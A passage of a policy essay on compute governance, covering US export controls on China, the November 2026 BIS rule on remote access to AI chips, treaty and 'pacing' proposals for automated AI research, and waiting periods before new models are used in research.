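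Rhodium Group's scenarios allow a rough test of the objection. Suppose strict enforcement causes Chinese production to grow fast, while a transactional policy would have kept it slow. The ratio in 2030 is 5 either way, so self-reliance would cancel the effect of strict enforcement by then. But the United States would have had a larger lead in 2027, and if AI research becomes largely automated in the next few years, that earlier lead could matter more than the ratio in 2030. Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period, because a Chinese industry growing that fast would keep expanding after 2030.

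Chinese production also depends on foreign machines. China imported about 90 immersion lithography systems, which print circuits onto chips, in each of 2024 and 2025. If imports continue at that rate, China could approach or match American AI chip production within a decade, according to ChinaTalk. How fast China becomes self-reliant depends partly on whether the US and its allies keep selling it those machines.

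## Rules that reach experiment and inference compute

Export controls apply to a chip however its buyer plans to use it, so they limit experiments and inference as well as training. Most rules aimed directly at AI developers are narrower. For example, the EU's training threshold is 10^25 operations, but a company could use ten times that many on trial runs and running AI researchers without getting any closer to the limit.

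The uses of compute that a rule can limit depend largely on what it counts. A rule that counts chips sold or rented limits every use, because a company can't run anything on chips it can't get. A rule that counts the chips in one cluster limits only jobs that need a cluster above the rule's threshold. A rule about what a model may do can limit inference without counting chips.

Until November 2026, US rules on China mainly covered chip sales. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, set terms for selling some advanced chips directly to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS would review sales case by case and cap shipments at half the US volume. But Chinese companies could rent the chips they couldn't buy, often in Malaysia. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave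 America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate that rented chips supplied 24% of China's AI compute.

### The rule on rented compute

The Bureau of Industry and Security filed an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50), on 16 November 2026 to close this route. Under the rule, exporters need a licence if they know that advanced AI chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies a significant volume of compute. Those companies are the ones with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China, Russia and Iran.

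The licence requirement starts above 12 million TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. BIS wants to keep this capacity from "training or running" advanced models, so the requirement applies whether a customer uses the capacity for a full training run, for trials or to run AI researchers.

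BIS anticipated some ways around the threshold. It counts data centres together if they share workloads as one system, even if their only connection is digital, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule also covers a customer from outside China who trains models for a Chinese company. Sellers must find out who a data centre's own customers are. If the operator won't tell them, BIS presumes the sellers know the chips are for a restricted use unless they can resolve the doubt.

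The rule also covers chips that have already been delivered, which is unusual for an export rule. An operator abroad needs a licence if it starts renting installed chips to covered companies above the threshold (summary in the National Law Review, 2026). Operators who were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

Under one exception, operators need no licence for compute that customers use only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, as online shops and social media do. The exception requires a report to BIS, and according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it doesn't cover systems that generate new content.

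The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule isn't a ban. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and it supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have extended its powers to cloud computing. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and WilmerHale doubts whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

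The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also claims that a 2023 control already required a licence when a covered company used more than half of a data centre's compute. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable. Support for the rule within the government may also be uneven. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of a split between agencies.

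### What the threshold allows

According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a data centre crosses the threshold with 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or with 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. A January 2025 rule that the government never enforced would have let each customer import more than twice the threshold amount each year without a licence.

To convert the threshold into research, suppose the chips work with 16-bit numbers. Twelve million TPP is then 750,000 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, that comes to roughly 9 × 10^24 operations a year, just under the EU's threshold for a single model. Chips working with 8-bit numbers would do about twice as many. A company that put the whole year's allowance into one of the following uses could do this much:

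| Use of about 750 H100s for a year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Training runs the size of GPT-2's | about 4,500 |
| Studies the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla | about 90 |
| Typical innovations in 2028, on Barnett's projection | 9 |
| Training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's | 2 |
| AI agents experimenting as heavily as Prime Intellect's did | about 36 at once |
| AI researchers running no experiments | about 11,000 at once (range 600 to 470,000) |

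The allowance leaves room for a lot of small-scale research. It is more than 90 times the eight-H100 cap under which about half of the past innovations Barnett studied would still have been possible. But it is much too small for a company that wants to test many ideas on models close to the size of the largest ones.

For research done by AI, the threshold restricts experiments far more than thinking. At Epoch AI's estimate of about 15 workers per chip, it allows slightly more AI researchers than the leading AI companies have staff. But the last two rows of the table can't both be true, and a few dozen copies of an agent that experiments heavily would use up the allowance.

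A company might also stay below the threshold by renting from several operators, since BIS adds up capacity only within a data centre or a linked group. It could, for example, rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to spread a large training run over ten sites, but trial runs and AI researchers are easier to divide because the sites need to exchange little more than results and text. BIS could argue that sharing work in this way links the sites, and it can notify individual companies that they need a licence. BIS's definition of "linked" will therefore matter more for research than for training.

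### Proposals that would bind the leading developers

The rule doesn't limit how much research American companies can do. It doesn't apply to chips in US data centres, and the National Law Review notes that the rule's text doesn't cover even a Chinese company that rents capacity there.

In 2025, MIRI researchers, including Barnett, drafted a treaty that would bind the leaders as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. They would also require anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100s to keep it in a facility where inspectors could check how it was being used. Companies could still run existing models there.

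The limit on unmonitored clusters is about one forty-seventh of the US threshold for rented compute. Even so, the 16 H100s it allows could perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, enough to repeat the Chinchilla study twice, or could run about 230 AI researchers. Barnett's evidence suggests that many discoveries could be made with no more compute than such a limit allows, which helps explain why the draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. The MIRI researchers admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet, and that advances in AI methods could weaken the treaty.

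A less drastic proposal followed a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI development. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) find the term vague and suggest a definition. Under that definition, the government would decide which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move compute and staff to serving customers, building applications or making AI safer.

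Total compute need not shrink under this scheme, and AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Fist and colleagues contrast it with a proposed ban on new data centres, which would slow AI research but also prevent people from using new capacity for anything else. They leave the thresholds to later analysis, so nobody can yet calculate how much the scheme would slow research.

It would also require much better information about where compute goes. Fist and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide it between pretraining, later training, other research and commercial inference, and how much goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by humans. But they recommend voluntary publication and would reserve legal mandates for matters such as risk management and incidents. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scheme, because a government can't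 enforce a threshold on research if companies can keep the relevant figures secret. Anthropic withheld much of the comparable evidence from METR's published study. In September 2024 the US government proposed a standing requirement to report on frontier AI development, but it never finalised the rule.

### Making new models wait

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later models, a limit that doesn't involve counting chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation.

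A wait of this kind restricts one use of inference. The company can still run experiments on all its chips, and older models can still do research. How much time it loses depends on how much better the new model is. If a new model would make research twice as fast, a company that has to use the old one for 14 days does seven days' worth of the work it could have done. In general, a wait of w days costs w × (1 − 1/g) days, where g is how many times faster research goes with the new model:

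| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait costs | 60-day wait costs | 90-day wait costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5× | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2× | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10× | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

Developers therefore give up little under the rule while new models bring small gains, and much more if the gains become large. A long wait could also prevent runaway growth. With a 60-day wait, all the models doing research in any 60-day period existed before that period began, so they can't benefit from each other's improvements until later. Unlike a freeze on chips, a long wait works however easily AI labour can replace experiments.

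That protection has a gap, because software can improve without a new model. An older model might find a way to run twice as many copies of itself on the same chips, or write better scaffolding, and the research would speed up during the wait. A law would also have to define what counts as a new model. If every small update restarted the wait, companies might delay useful fixes. If updates didn't count, a company could make a series of them that added up to a much better model.

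Someone also has to check that the company is complying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and calls this the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AI companies aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

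### Chips that are already installed

Limits on sales affect how fast a company adds chips, but it keeps the ones it has. The November rule can take rented compute away from Chinese companies, but the chips remain in use. Mint suggests that American companies, which face obstacles to building data centres at home, could rent the chips instead, or that the rule could cause a rush to smuggle them into China.

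If rented chips are 24% of the Institute for Progress's estimate for China, they are equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. Adding them to the more than 30 million in the United States would increase the American total by less than 4%, so the effect on American research as a whole would be small. But 1.1 million is about as many as OpenAI had in total in 2025. If one leading developer rented most of those chips, a rule intended to slow Chinese research could noticeably speed up that developer's research.

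A government that wanted to cut an American company's research compute would have to limit how the company uses chips it already has. The difficulty is that research and customer services run on the same hardware. Suppose a regulator wanted to cut OpenAI's research and training compute from Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 620,000 H100 equivalents to a fifth, or 124,000. Another 480,000 mostly served customers. There are two ways to do it:

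- **Cap all use.** The company could put every remaining chip into research, so a cap guarantees the result only if it limits the total to 124,000. That is an 89% cut, and the public could lose most or all of the company's services.
- **Cap research alone.** Customers keep their 480,000 chips, but the regulator has to detect research disguised as customer service. If the company disguised research on just a tenth of those chips, it would have 39% more research compute than allowed.

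A large training run is fairly easy to recognise by its size and length, but inference for research is much harder to identify. An AI researcher fixing a bug in a training program and a customer's coding agent fixing a bug in a website may be copies of the same model, producing similar text on the same chips. Training and inference also overlap, since a company training a model to reason has to run it to produce attempts before it can reward the successful ones. BIS could make an exception for recommender systems because they are different programs from the models it is concerned about.

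A regulator could limit a company's internal use of compute without judging the content of each request. The company knows which requests come from its own staff and systems, and its experiments are internal too. But a cap on internal use would also restrict safety research and ordinary office work. A company could also evade the cap by buying services from an affiliate and having the purchase recorded as an outside customer's. To catch this, inspectors would need to see accounts and customer records as well as chips.

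Better verification technology might eventually make this easier. Fist and colleagues propose a consortium of government and industry to develop it, with test sites and a fully verifiable data centre. They also recommend that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without its owner's cooperation. Until such methods work, a cap that applies only to research depends heavily on what the company tells inspectors.

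### Slowing down while China doesn't

Proposals to slow American research usually include controls on China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. His three-step plan combines limits at home with continued export controls, and he supports three bills on chip controls. Fist and colleagues likewise say any measure should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.

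Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. As a rough estimate, if American companies worked at half their usual pace for a year while Chinese developers kept theirs, the lead would fall to one month. Losing 24% of their compute would slow Chinese developers' research by about 13% to 19%, depending on how much of it AI does. If their overall progress slowed by as much, the lead after a year would instead be about two and a half to three and a half months. So the November rule could offset part of such an American slowdown, but only if BIS enforces it and Chinese companies can't replace the chips.

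But if the leaders slowed down, Chinese developers probably would too, because they would have less to copy. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier forward itself, and he thinks the risk can be managed. The United States has six to twelve times as much compute as China, so it could probably slow down somewhat and keep its lead even without tighter controls. The danger would grow if the slowdown lasted for years, because Chinese developers would have time to catch up and more reason to explore on their own.

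Export controls also don't make American companies slow down. They give companies more room to be cautious, but a company competing mainly with other American companies has little reason to use that room unless its rivals do the same. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

Chip controls could also make an agreement with China harder to reach, because Beijing may see little reason to accept limits from a government that is restricting its access to chips. But a country short of chips may be more willing to accept limits that also bind its rival. Fist and colleagues recommend closing gaps in the controls while using talks with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare verification. Verification would also help American regulators, because a company that could show a foreign inspector what its chips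 were running could show them the same thing.
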